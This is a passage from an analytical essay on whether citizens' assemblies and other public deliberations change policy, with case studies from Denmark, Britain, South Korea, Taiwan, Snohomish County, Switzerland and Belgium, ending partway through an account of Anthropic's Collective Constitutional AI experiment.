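People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* reaches a much more positive conclusion. The organisation, which supports people who run and promote participatory programmes, summarised 66 studies from 24 countries in 19 findings. According to the summary, assemblies reliably increase their members' knowledge, skills and confidence in politics, and people who only hear about an assembly become more trusting and more willing to take part in politics. The summary also says that assemblies can overcome deadlocks and give politicians a mandate for long-term policies.

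Much of this is compatible with the less favourable studies because it concerns different questions. Members can learn a great deal at an assembly that has no effect on policy. Assemblies can also break deadlocks, as seven recommendations in the six-assembly study did. But Pfeffer and colleagues also found that, outside France, recommendations almost never changed a decision in any way.

People Powered supports each finding with at least three studies, which shows that an effect has occurred more than once but not how many assemblies lacked it. Researchers are also more likely to write about an assembly that achieved something. The real disagreement is over public trust, where the Irish experiment suggests that the benefit depends heavily on what the government does next. The favourable review is reliable enough for an organiser who wants to educate the participants, but the study of six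 assemblies is a better guide for one who wants to change a law.

### Whether decisions become more just

None of these measures shows whether the resulting decisions are more just. A study of ambition would record an ambitious climate policy as a success even if it hurt poor households, as the yellow vests said the fuel tax did. *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 articles on minipublics about climate and energy and found that researchers had neglected effects including justice and accountability. There is therefore little evidence on whether assemblies make climate policy fairer.

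The best evidence on justice comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's money. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began the practice in 1989, and many other Brazilian cities followed. At neighbourhood meetings, residents proposed projects such as paving a street or building a sewer, and elected delegates who negotiated a list of priorities with the city. Porto Alegre's rules gave extra weight to districts with worse services. Anyone could attend the meetings, so they were not minipublics.

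Sónia Gonçalves found in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil* (2014) that, between 1990 and 2004, Brazilian municipalities with participatory budgeting spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health, and that this shift was associated with lower infant mortality. In *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (2014), Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler found that larger Brazilian cities with participatory budgeting also had higher health spending and lower infant mortality. The association was much stronger where participatory budgeting had lasted longer.

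Families without clean water or sewers lose more babies to infection, and they know which streets have no sewer. If they can direct money there, fewer babies die. A fall in infant deaths is a better test of justice than a council's adoption of a recommendation, because it shows that deprivation fell among the people who suffered most from it. The change is also evidence about power, since residents who had been subject to the city's decisions now made some of them.

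Neither study was an experiment, and cities that adopted participatory budgeting differed from those that didn't. The left-wing Workers' Party promoted the practice and might have spent more on health without it. Touchton and Wampler found that the benefits were greater under the party's mayors, which suggests that political commitment contributed to the results.

Money was also important, because the right to allocate a budget gives residents little power when there is little to spend. Font and colleagues point out that Porto Alegre was richer than many other Brazilian cities and had recently raised taxes. They cite an earlier study by Carew Boulding and Wampler that found limited effects in many other cities and attributed them to a lack of funds.

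### Delegating power

Brazil, Spain, Ireland and France all provide some evidence that participation has more effect when someone in authority commits to funding, a referendum or legislation before the results are known. None of it is conclusive, because politicians who make such commitments are probably more willing to act anyway. But the commitment itself can also help, because it gives journalists and campaigners a promise to hold politicians to and makes it politically harder to back out later. In participatory budgeting, it also removes some of the stages at which officials could alter a proposal.

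Pfeffer concludes that minipublics depend too much on the politicians whose incentives they are supposed to correct, and suggests trying ways to reduce that dependence. A minipublic might be able to delay a law, force a vote in parliament or form a second legislative chamber. Surveys suggest that most people do not want minipublics to take binding decisions on their own, which fits Lafont's objection that citizens who were not selected should not have to defer to those who were. The power to delay a law or force a vote is easier to defend, because an elected body still makes the final decision.

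Governments could also give assemblies limited control over money. A city buying benefit software could set aside a tenth of the contract's value and let a jury of residents, with extra seats for claimants, decide which safeguards to spend it on. The jury might pay for more officials to review refusals, or for independent advisers to help people appeal. The city council would still decide whether to buy the software, but it could no longer adopt only the jury's cheapest recommendations.

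## What public deliberation changed in earlier technologies

A jury that chooses safeguards for benefit software has to accept that the software exists. To influence which technologies exist, the public has to deliberate earlier, when there is less evidence to discuss. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its direction fairly cheaply, but nobody knows which of its effects will matter. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built factories and people have arranged their lives around the technology, so change is slow and expensive. For example, the planners who routed the highways that limit where Sandy can work could hardly have predicted her commute, and moving those highways now would cost far more than choosing different routes would have then.

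Ordinary people cannot predict the effects either. The argument for involving them early is that decisions under uncertainty depend heavily on value judgments, such as how much evidence of safety to demand and who should have to provide it. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering added another argument in a 2004 report on nanotechnology, which called for public debate "before deeply entrenched or polarized positions appear". Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, quote the report and doubt that early discussion will prevent later conflict. A government that hopes to prevent conflict this way may be more interested in calming opposition to a technology than in letting the public steer it.

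### Danish consensus conferences

Denmark was the first country to hold public deliberations on new technologies regularly. Its Board of Technology, founded in 1986, developed the consensus conference, in which a small panel of citizens questions experts in public and writes a joint report. According to *Consensus Conferences*, panels usually had 12 to 15 people, and members of parliament could request a conference several months before they had to deal with an issue. Participedia, an online database of participatory processes, says the Board chose citizens by lot, but *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston, 1998) says European organisers relied on people who answered advertisements.

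The first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture, and the Board timed it to coincide with a debate in parliament. The government had set aside 500 million kroner over four years for biotechnology research and development, according to Folketingstidende, the parliamentary record. Levidow (2009) reports in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology?* that parliament accepted one of the panel's main recommendations and excluded animals from the national gene technology programme.

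The panel probably contributed to that vote, but parliament was already cautious. In 1986 a "green" majority had passed a law against releasing genetically modified organisms unless enough was known about the ecological consequences. The law amounted to a ban for several years. Nobody knows whether the same majority would have excluded animals without the panel's advice.

Later conferences have a mixed record. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, parliament decided against irradiating any food except dry spices. Guston mentions a claim that another 1989 conference, on human genome research, led to legislation. But Horst and Irwin found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into Danish policy. In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament and concluded that participation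 helps parliament assess technology but cannot replace parliament's own assessment. Joss also thought participation worked better where civil society was strong.

Levidow's account of what followed the 1987 conference supports this. The Board and an adult education association backed more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology, and parliament funded environmental groups and unions to hold their own debates. A parliamentary committee then used the environmental groups' questions to press regulators on whether modified crops would change farming methods and weedkiller use. Danish officials later proposed that the European Union assess these effects too. The conference was only one part of this wider debate, so it was not solely responsible for these results.

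The public had less influence over who controlled the technology. A panel in 1999 wanted to stop genetically modified products "becoming controlled by monopolistic companies", but the government responded mainly by regulating physical risks more strictly. Levidow finds the same pattern across Europe, where deliberation helped people hold governments to account for how they regulated modified crops, but not for the decision to promote them. This is a serious limit by the standard of structural justice, since a farmer can depend on a single seed company even if its seeds are safe.

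A new government threatened to close the Board in 2002, and its funding fell. The Board had held more than 20 consensus conferences by 2011, when the state dissolved it and a private foundation took over its work.

### GM Nation?

Britain held a much larger debate on genetically modified crops in 2003, after years of protest. *The origins of the debate*, by the debate's official evaluators, describes the circumstances of the government's decision. An informal moratorium on growing the crops was about to end, results from large field trials were due, activists were destroying trial crops, and the United States was threatening a trade complaint against the European Union. The government promised to take public opinion into account "as far as possible".

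The debate, called GM Nation?, ran alongside separate official reviews of the science and the economics. Hagan reported in *Public debate or PR stunt?* that, before it began, the government's own advisers called the £250,000 budget "derisory" and warned that the debate might look like a public relations exercise.

Several hundred meetings drew over 20,000 people, most of them critical or sceptical of the crops. Anyone could attend, and an industry coalition complained that activists had hijacked the debate. The organisers also ran focus groups that excluded politically active people, which biased those groups in the opposite direction. They gave the groups arguments from both sides without naming the organisations that had made them, so participants couldn't tell whether a reassuring claim came from a university or a seed company.

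The official evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, judged the process innovative but found important flaws. Their representative survey suggested that outright opposition was less common in the population than at the meetings.

In March 2004 the government opposed the commercial growing of modified beet and oilseed rape and approved one type of modified maize with conditions. These decisions matched the results of the field trials, in which the beet and rape had harmed farmland wildlife and the maize had been better for wildlife than the conventional crop. If the government had followed the meetings, it would probably have rejected all three. The evidence that the debate changed the decision is weak, though it may have encouraged the government to attach conditions to the maize. The manufacturer soon gave up on the maize, complaining about the conditions.

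### South Korea's unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to stop work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. By then they were 29.5% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. Moon's government suspended construction and asked a commission to find out whether the public wanted them finished. Aju Daily reported that Moon had promised to respect whatever the commission recommended.

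The commission interviewed about 20,000 people by telephone and invited 500 to deliberate, with attention to demographics. The participants heard competing experts and talked in small groups, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). They also received a 70-page sourcebook, for which the commission wrote the background chapters and each side of the dispute wrote its own case. Of the 478 people who attended the September orientation, 471 were still there for the final survey after a three-day session in October. Attendance may have been so high partly because the participants knew their answer would count.

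In the final survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them. A stable electricity supply was a main reason for finishing them, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. Moon accepted the result and asked supporters of the election pledge to accept it too, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*.

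This is stronger evidence of impact than Denmark or Britain provides, because the government did the opposite of what Moon had promised voters. But he might have dropped the pledge anyway, since abandoning the reactors would have wasted a great deal of money and the commission gave him a respectable way to avoid that. The retreat was also limited, since most participants favoured relying less on nuclear power and Moon kept that goal. At a minimum, the deliberation made it much easier to finish the reactors, because Moon would have found it hard to break his promise if 60% had voted to abandon them.

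The process did less well on justice. The Diplomat criticised it for allowing too little time and neglecting people who lived near the plant. A national sample of 471 would include very few of them, although they would bear most of the harm from an accident. Deaf residents face the same problem in a city-wide lottery. Extra seats for people near the plant, or a separate local panel, would have helped.

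### Uber in Taiwan

UberX, Uber's cheaper service, used private cars and drivers without taxi licences. Taiwan's transport ministry wanted Uber to obey the rules for passenger transport, but Uber said it was an information service, and its fines mounted. According to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, a new premier wanted to change how the government made policy. The government worked with g0v, a network of volunteer programmers that had created a consultation process called vTaiwan.

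vTaiwan first tested Polis in August 2015, in its discussion of Uber, according to The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the software. The opening page, *UberX 自用車載客*, asked whether UberX should have to follow the same laws as taxis and car-rental firms. Anyone could take part. The organisers promised only to ask the transport ministry to respond and then to decide whether to continue the discussion.

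Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* reports that participants at first formed four opinion groups, which soon merged into two. The groups disagreed about Uber itself but shared some demands, such as insurance for passengers. The organisers presented the common ground to Uber and the ministry, and Uber replied publicly. In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi that customers could book through an app. Uber left Taiwan in early 2017, after fines rose steeply, and returned two months later using licensed rental cars.

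The discussion probably affected the content of the rules, because it gave officials a list of demands that both groups supported. Yet the ministry already regarded Uber as a transport company and would have had to regulate it somehow. Later rules also changed drivers' work considerably. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2019) interviewed drivers who had worked through three phases of regulation. The drivers felt that the rules had made their work legitimate, but they also had to cope with restrictions on who could use the platforms. The process worked less well on some other subjects. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) called vTaiwan promising but said that politics was holding it back.

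### An American panel with no client

A careful study of the first American consensus conference found almost no effect on policy. Fifteen people from the Boston area met at Tufts University in April 1997 to discuss telecommunications and the future of democracy. A group of universities, non-profits and other organisations ran the panel for about $64,000. The panelists attended two preparatory weekends, questioned 16 experts and wrote a four-page statement.

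Guston and a class of graduate students interviewed 37 people seven to nine months later, including 14 of the panelists. None could name a law, regulation or budget that the panel had changed. Congress had passed its main telecommunications law the year before, and the remaining decisions were too detailed for such a broad report. The panelists had also chosen to avoid the issues that regulators were about to decide. No public body had asked for the panel's advice, so none had to respond to it. A snowstorm also kept a reporter from *The New York Times* away.

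Nine of the 14 panelists said they had learned at least something about telecommunications, and two enrolled in computer classes. But only four felt better able to influence public decisions, although one of the organisers had "no doubt" that the panelists felt more empowered. The panel had mainly been a test of whether the format would work in the United States, and Guston considered it a success on those terms. But he wrote that continuing to hold panels without seeking ways to influence policy would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

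### Three conditions for impact

The American panel lacked a pending decision, a promise made in advance and an institution responsible for following up. The other cases had these to different degrees:

| Case | Decision pending | Promise in advance | Responsibility for follow-up | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1987 | Yes | No known promise to adopt the advice | Board with links to parliament | Probable |
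| Britain, 2003 | Yes | Vague | Government, with much discretion | Weak evidence |
| South Korea, 2017 | Yes | Specific and public | President and government | Strong evidence |
| Taiwan, 2015 | Yes | To seek a ministry's response | Volunteers and ministry | Probable, on the details |
| United States, 1997 | No | None | None | None found |

A pending decision seems almost necessary for public deliberation to change policy, but it is not enough, because Britain had one and its debate changed little. The difference between Britain and South Korea suggests that a specific promise to follow the result helps. But the two countries also used different methods. South Korea put a yes-or-no question to a selected sample, while Britain held open meetings on a broad subject. A government can more easily promise to follow the answer to a clear question, so the wording of the question and the promise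 may reinforce each other. An institution responsible for running deliberation is not enough either, because the Danish Board organised all of Denmark's consensus conferences and few directly changed the law.

Five well-known cases cannot show which condition matters most. They also cannot rule out that governments choose deliberation when they are already willing to act. A willing government is more likely to schedule a deliberation before a decision, make a promise and assign someone to follow up, so all three conditions could be signs of willingness rather than causes of impact.

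France fits this explanation well. It held a citizens' conference on genetically modified crops in 1998, and the panel asked for stricter rules, wider scientific advice and public research on ecological risks. The government announced similar measures the same month, but Levidow notes that its policy was already moving towards them. Some in the government had not accepted the changes, and the panel helped those who wanted them. Denmark's restrictive law and Taiwan's reforming premier also fit the explanation.

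South Korea fits less well, because Moon had publicly committed to the opposite result. However, a government can be willing to accept either answer without preferring the one it gets. That willingness damages the case for deliberation much less, since the public's answer can still decide what the government does. The best test of impact is therefore whether a government follows an answer it did not want, and South Korea is the only clear example among these cases.

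### What carries over to AI

The risks of AI are uncertain, as those of genetically modified organisms were, so someone again has to decide who must reduce that uncertainty. Denmark's 1986 law required enough knowledge of the risks before anyone released a modified organism. In a German assessment of modified crops in 1991–92, by contrast, critics had to provide evidence of risk, and regulators would have made the same decision even if supporters had shown no benefit. An assembly could decide whether an AI laboratory must show that a model is safe enough to release or a regulator must show that it is dangerous.

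Expertise is also concentrated in both fields. The German organisers invited environmental groups but refused their request to compare modified crops with other ways of controlling weeds. The groups then had to comment on long technical reports, which one of their experts compared to "throwing paper on top of people". They eventually withdrew. Similar problems could arise if an AI laboratory gave an assembly hundreds of pages of test results and no help in reading them.

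Regulators of earlier technologies also faced commercial pressure, and deliberation can sometimes help officials resist it. In 1994, when the biotechnology industry wanted looser rules, British environment officials found a report by a citizens' panel useful for defending the existing ones.

AI changes faster than nuclear power. South Korea could pause construction of two reactors for three months, at an expected cost of $88 million, without the reactors changing while participants deliberated. AI laboratories may release new models while an assembly is still hearing evidence about the old ones. A standing panel that can be called on at short notice may therefore suit AI better than a single conference. Frequent releases have the advantage of giving governments and companies new decisions on which to seek advice. But customers may by then depend on the previous model, so Collingridge's problem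 remains.

Control over the technology also differs. The Danish parliament could exclude animals from a research programme because the state was funding the programme, and South Korea's reactors belonged to a state-controlled company. The most capable AI models belong to private companies. A government that promises to regulate these companies in line with an assembly's advice needs either the legal power to do so or the companies' consent.

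Most governments also have no frontier laboratory to regulate at home. Taiwan's experience is more relevant to them than Denmark's or South Korea's, because Taiwan could set conditions for Uber, a foreign company, to operate on its roads. A country that imports AI can likewise decide whether its welfare offices may use a model and with what checks, but it has much less influence over how fast a laboratory in California trains the next one.

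## Public deliberation on AI run for governments

A county has even less influence over frontier laboratories than Taiwan has, but it can decide which AI tools its own staff use. In the spring of 2026, Snohomish County, home to more than 870,000 people in the Seattle metropolitan area, asked a civic assembly for advice on this. It was the largest place in the United States to have held a civic assembly, and the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes it as the first to use one for AI policy.

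### Snohomish County's civic assembly

The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold the assembly, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). The organisers say the assembly was a response to news reports that city officials in the area had used ChatGPT to write speeches, answer residents' emails and draft policy, although the main reports came out the month after the vote. Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, ran the assembly, and five foundations paid for it.

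Accounts of the assembly give it either 40 or 29 members because some people dropped out. According to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, Civic Genius selected 40 people, 32 came on the first day, and 29 worked on the final recommendations. Most of the losses happened before the first meeting, when alternates could still have filled the seats. Civic Genius had mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations, to reach people without a permanent address. It provided childcare and paid each member $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, less than the state's minimum wage.

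Members were asked how the Snohomish County government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* adds "or if it should at all", but the county was already using it. On the first weekend, members saw a list of AI tools in use, including licence plate cameras and a program that suggests questions to 911 operators during calls. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using all this.

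Members heard from university researchers, people from AI companies and a visiting former prime minister of Norway, but not from county employees. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members objected, as did Nate Nehring, one of the two council members who sponsored the assembly. Excluding staff was probably a mistake, because they could have explained how often the 911 program gives bad suggestions, and appearing as witnesses would not have given them control over the recommendations. The speakers did include the head of Civic Marketplace, a company that supported and helped write Greene Barrett's favourable account.

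On the last weekend, the members voted anonymously on more than 50 proposals. Thirty-five got the 80% support they needed, including these:

- The county should use AI only when it is the best solution to a problem. This was the only unanimous recommendation.
- If an algorithm's result would harm a resident, an employee must check it and the resident must be able to appeal.
- The county should tell residents immediately when they are communicating with an AI system.
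- The county should audit its AI systems, and audit the riskier ones more often.
- A board of technical experts, residents and county employees should oversee the county's use of AI.

Another proposal, that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job, got 23 of 29 votes (79%), one fewer than it needed. It would have passed at the lower end of the range that DemocracyNext recommends. The final report still lists it among the proposals with "broad support", so the council could adopt it anyway. But the high threshold kept the proposal that would have done most for workers like Denise off the main list.

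Members were due to present their report to the council on July 8. A few days later, Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported that the council had recognized their work. This recognition did not commit the council to any of the proposals, though The Herald had said in January that the council was expected to explain which ones it would carry out and why. Jared Mead, the other sponsor, told Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, that the council probably could not adopt everything but that filing the report away would be a disappointment. The council does not appear to have adopted any of the recommendations by November 2, when both sponsors were due to speak about the assembly at an online event hosted by New America. The event announcement mentioned the 35 recommendations but did not mention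 a decision on them.

The council made one relevant decision that summer. *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (Richmond, 2026) reported on June 25 that it had paused the construction of data centres for at least six months. The pause came about two weeks before the assembly members were due to present their report, and there is no public evidence that the assembly influenced it. Some members had wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but facilitators had kept steering them back to the remit. A few members wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the organisers agreed to print these as an appendix.

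Any later AI policy will need the same scrutiny, because county staff might have proposed some of the same rules anyway. The county's communications director said they were already working on how to use AI thoughtfully. The best evidence of impact would be an expensive or inconvenient measure that staff had not planned, such as the oversight board.

### A university's assembly in Switzerland

An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland had a much wider remit but no government backing. The AI Center at EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, convened it with the University of Geneva in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) names the centre and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz as the funders but gives no total cost.

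The organisers invited 7,000 randomly chosen people aged 16 or over to fill in a questionnaire. Of the 734 who did, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and the organisers drew 40 members from this group by lottery. The lottery reduced the share of graduates from 49% of the volunteers to 37.5% of the members. It did less to include people in a weak economic position, as very few members were unemployed and most said their households had enough money or more than enough. The assembly therefore had to discuss job losses with little first-hand experience of unemployment among its members.

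The members chose their own issues. They identified eight on the first weekend, reduced these to five on the second and wrote 20 proposals, some for society at large and some for policymakers. These were the main ones for policymakers:

| Issue | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Role of the state | A federal office for AI; lasting funding for research and development |
| Access and healthy use | Experts to train and advise the public; more money for sport, culture and other ways of meeting people |
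| Work | A tax or levy on providers that cause lasting job losses through AI; better support for changing careers, for example through unemployment insurance |
| Origin of content | Official recognition for a label on work made by humans; stronger copyright |
| Responsible use | New laws and an independent audit body; a task force on cybercrime |

The proposals on work fit Denise's case closely. Better unemployment insurance could support her for longer while she retrained, and the levy would make someone more powerful than Denise pay for her transition. But the levy proposal is a single line, so officials would have to decide whether the laboratory, the rival insurers or her own employer counts as the provider that caused her job loss.

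The members asked for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL, the assembly's convenor, as a possible recipient. A professor from EPFL's AI Center had given the introductory lecture. On average, members also left with a more favourable view of AI. Neither result proves that the organisers influenced them. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and in the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while 10% trusted technology companies. Still, both results would be easier to interpret if the convenor had not stood to gain research funding.

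Two members of the Swiss parliament spoke to the assembly on its first day, but the report mentions no official promise to respond. EPFL AI Center accurately describes the proposals as a "working basis" for political and academic discussion and plans to publicise them. The assembly is in much the same position as the American panel of 1997, which also had no client.

### Panels in Belgium and Britain

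Belgium's government convened a citizens' panel on AI, but the panel met too late to affect the main decision. In the first half of 2024, Belgium chaired the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate and approve laws. Its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised the panel during this period because AI had suddenly become prominent. Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that 16,000 invitations had produced a panel of 60 people, who first met in late February.

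The panel considered AI and the role the EU could play in it. Its members produced nine key messages about what is and is not desirable in the development of AI, rather than a list of recommendations, according to Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The first was that AI should help human workers without replacing them, as Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports. An announcement on Press Club Brussels' website said there was still a gap between the citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act, especially on deepfakes and AI's effects on the environment.

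The panel had little chance to reduce that distance. Negotiators had agreed on the main content of the AI Act in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met. The Council gave the act its final approval on May 21, 2024, and the panel presented its results to politicians and companies four days later. The panel's messages could still influence how officials apply the act or what they propose next, but it is hard to tell whether anyone has followed a message as general as that AI should help workers without replacing them.

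Britain's People's Panel on AI had the opposite problem, because it met at a good time but the government had not asked for it. In November 2023, the British government held an international summit on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Connected by Data, a campaign group, organised the panel with support from the Mozilla Foundation and others (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI*). About a dozen people from across England followed the summit for a week by attending public events held alongside it and questioning experts. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*).

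Four months later, Connected by Data (2024) reported that the panel was "still having a ripple effect" on policy discussions. This is weak evidence of impact because it comes from the organisers and does not identify any decision that the panel changed. The government had made no commitment that anyone could hold it to.

### Taiwan's deliberation on information integrity

Taiwan has the best-known case in which a law followed a deliberation on AI. By early 2024, criminals were using AI-generated images of celebrities to advertise fake investments online. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. In March, about 450 people took part in an online deliberation on information integrity, meaning how to keep false and fraudulent material from misleading the public. They met in video groups of about ten, using software developed at Stanford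 University, and discussed what to require of the large internet platforms.

In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who is paying for an advertisement. A platform that fails to remove a fraudulent advertisement in time can share liability for the victims' losses. These duties fall on some of the most powerful companies involved rather than on the people who see the advertisements. This is unusual among the cases here, and it is how duties should be assigned under Young's account of responsibility.

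The sequence of events makes the deliberation's influence plausible but does not prove it. Some law of this kind would probably have passed anyway, because legislators had already imposed similar duties for investment advertisements in 2023 and fraud was a major public complaint. The deliberation did give the ministry evidence that a varied group of citizens supported strong duties after discussing them, which would have helped it answer any objection from the platforms that the public feared censorship. As with Uber, the deliberation most likely affected the law's details and how easily it passed.

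### Open consultations in three countries

Governments more often invite anyone to send written comments on AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations. The United States asked about models with weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) that anyone can download. Colombia asked about a national plan for adopting AI ethically, and Australia asked how to support responsible AI.

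| | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 | Australia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | About five weeks | Nine days | About two months |
| Written responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) |
| What the government did with them | Mentioned the comments without showing their effect | Published a final plan six days later with the same structure and content | Published a reply linking comments to planned measures |

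The American call contained nine main questions and 52 smaller ones, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The science ministry later told the researchers that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. The document's unchanged structure and the six-day turnaround suggest that any changes were small.

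Australia made the most effort. It held 11 roundtables and an online town hall, which 345 people attended. At the time, an inquiry was about to report on Robodebt, a programme that had unlawfully used automated tools to demand repayment of supposed welfare overpayments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to respond. Many Australians had learned from it that a benefit algorithm can harm people who can't easily challenge it.

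Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. The evidence supports this for Colombia and the United States, but their conclusion seems a little harsh on Australia, which told the public what it had heard and what it planned to do, and answered points from a software company, an insurance association and an anonymous individual. However, people had asked for a say, and the main measure that the researchers trace to the comments was a temporary group of experts, which stopped work in September 2024.

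The researchers also criticise the low turnout, which was below 1% of the population in each country. That figure alone is a poor reason to prefer an assembly, since the one in Snohomish County had 29 members, about 0.003% of residents. The more serious problem is that respondents were self-selected. Anonymous Americans strongly favoured openly available models, for example, but their comments are not evidence that other Americans agreed. An online deliberation, such as Washington, D.C.'s on AI, can include more people than an assembly while still having them consider one another's reasons. But it has the same self-selection problem as a consultation unless the organisers also invite people at random, as Taiwan did.

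### What citizens asked for

The deliberations produced similar requests. Citizens wanted people to make the important decisions. Snohomish County's members wanted a human to have the final say, and the Swiss members called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on what it may decide by itself. Citizens also wanted to know when they are dealing with a machine. In the Swiss survey, 90% agreed that AI systems should always disclose that they are AI, and one Snohomish member was pleased to find that nearly everyone hated automated calls. Citizens also commonly asked for independent oversight, whether by a county board, a Swiss audit body or the global institution that the British panel proposed.

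Companies and experts ask for most of these things too, as the Brussels jury's organisers noticed about its principles. The EU's AI Act already requires chatbots to identify themselves in most cases. Citizens added more when they departed from the official agenda. The Belgian panel and some Snohomish members raised environmental costs, which the AI Act and the county's remit had largely left out. The Swiss members wanted more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people would not spend all their time with machines, which few AI policy specialists would have proposed.

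Hardly any of the recommendations addressed whether companies should build more powerful systems. Snohomish County's remit excluded the question. The Swiss members could have raised it, and 63% of the people surveyed beforehand were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members did write that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but they concluded that politicians should act faster, not that laboratories should slow down, and they asked for more public money for AI development. They may have addressed the institutions they knew. Asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% of survey respondents chose the Swiss government and only 7% chose international organisations. The British panel, which had spent its week following a summit on advanced AI, came closest to the question with its proposal for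 a global governing body.

The official questions also mostly left out inequality, and ownership even more so. Snohomish County asked about its own use of AI, which is reasonable for a county but leaves out who profits from the tools it buys. The Swiss members addressed more of this because they could choose their issues. Their levy would share some of the money made from AI. They also wanted lasting support for Apertus, an open language model built by Swiss public institutions, which would give the country an alternative to foreign companies' models. They did not propose to change who owns or controls those companies.

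### Proposals for national and standing assemblies

Some members wanted citizens to stay involved after their own assembly ended. One Snohomish member said the oversight board should classify each AI system by risk and decide how to audit it. The Swiss proposals include commissions, audits and further citizens' assemblies to check whether the authorities carry out their AI strategies. A standing body would also keep up with AI better than a new panel for each model.

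National or standing assemblies on AI also have some support among people who advise governments. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended public deliberation of this kind in reports in December 2025 and June 2026, and a 2026 report from Edinburgh did the same. To act on these recommendations, a government would still have to pay for an assembly, set its remit and agree to respond to it.

Ireland's assemblies on marriage and abortion would be a misleading guide to what an AI assembly could achieve there, because most AI policy needs no constitutional change and therefore no referendum. Without a referendum, ministries could weaken a long list of proposals one at a time, as happened in France. EU law also limits what Ireland can do alone. A Scottish assembly would face a different problem, because the Scottish government runs hospitals and schools but the British parliament controls most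 of the law on technology companies. The assembly could usefully decide what checks a Scottish hospital should make before using an AI system. To set conditions for the company that trains the system, it would have to persuade the British government, which would not have convened it.

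## How AI companies have used public input

If an AI company asked a Scottish assembly for advice and acted on it, the assembly would not have to persuade the British government. Since 2023, several companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave.

A company asks a sample of people a question, and they respond by voting on statements, writing their own, or ranking possible replies. Staff turn the results into written principles, then either train a model on those principles or revise the document that describes how the company's models should behave. They then test whether the model acts differently.

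Suppose most participants want a chatbot to admit when it is unsure about a benefit rule. Staff could write that down as a principle, train a model on it and test the model with 100 questions about obscure rules. But staff may merge the request with a vaguer one, or the trained model may still present guesses as facts.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, went through all of these stages in 2023. Anthropic was already using Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares pairs of replies against a list of principles, called a constitution, and learns from the comparisons. The company had compiled its standard list from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the public supplied the principles instead.

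They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They expected the filter to cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by then, but this is weak evidence, since 42% had not.

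The participants used Polis, which collects votes on short statements. The researchers wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by the standard constitution. They asked participants to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then made several choices that affected the result:

- They removed about three-quarters of the statements as duplicate, offensive, unintelligible or irrelevant, which left 275. One of the irrelevant ones would have had the AI report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.
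- They ranked the rest by Polis's measure of common ground, which multiplies the levels of support in each opinion group. Polis had found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.
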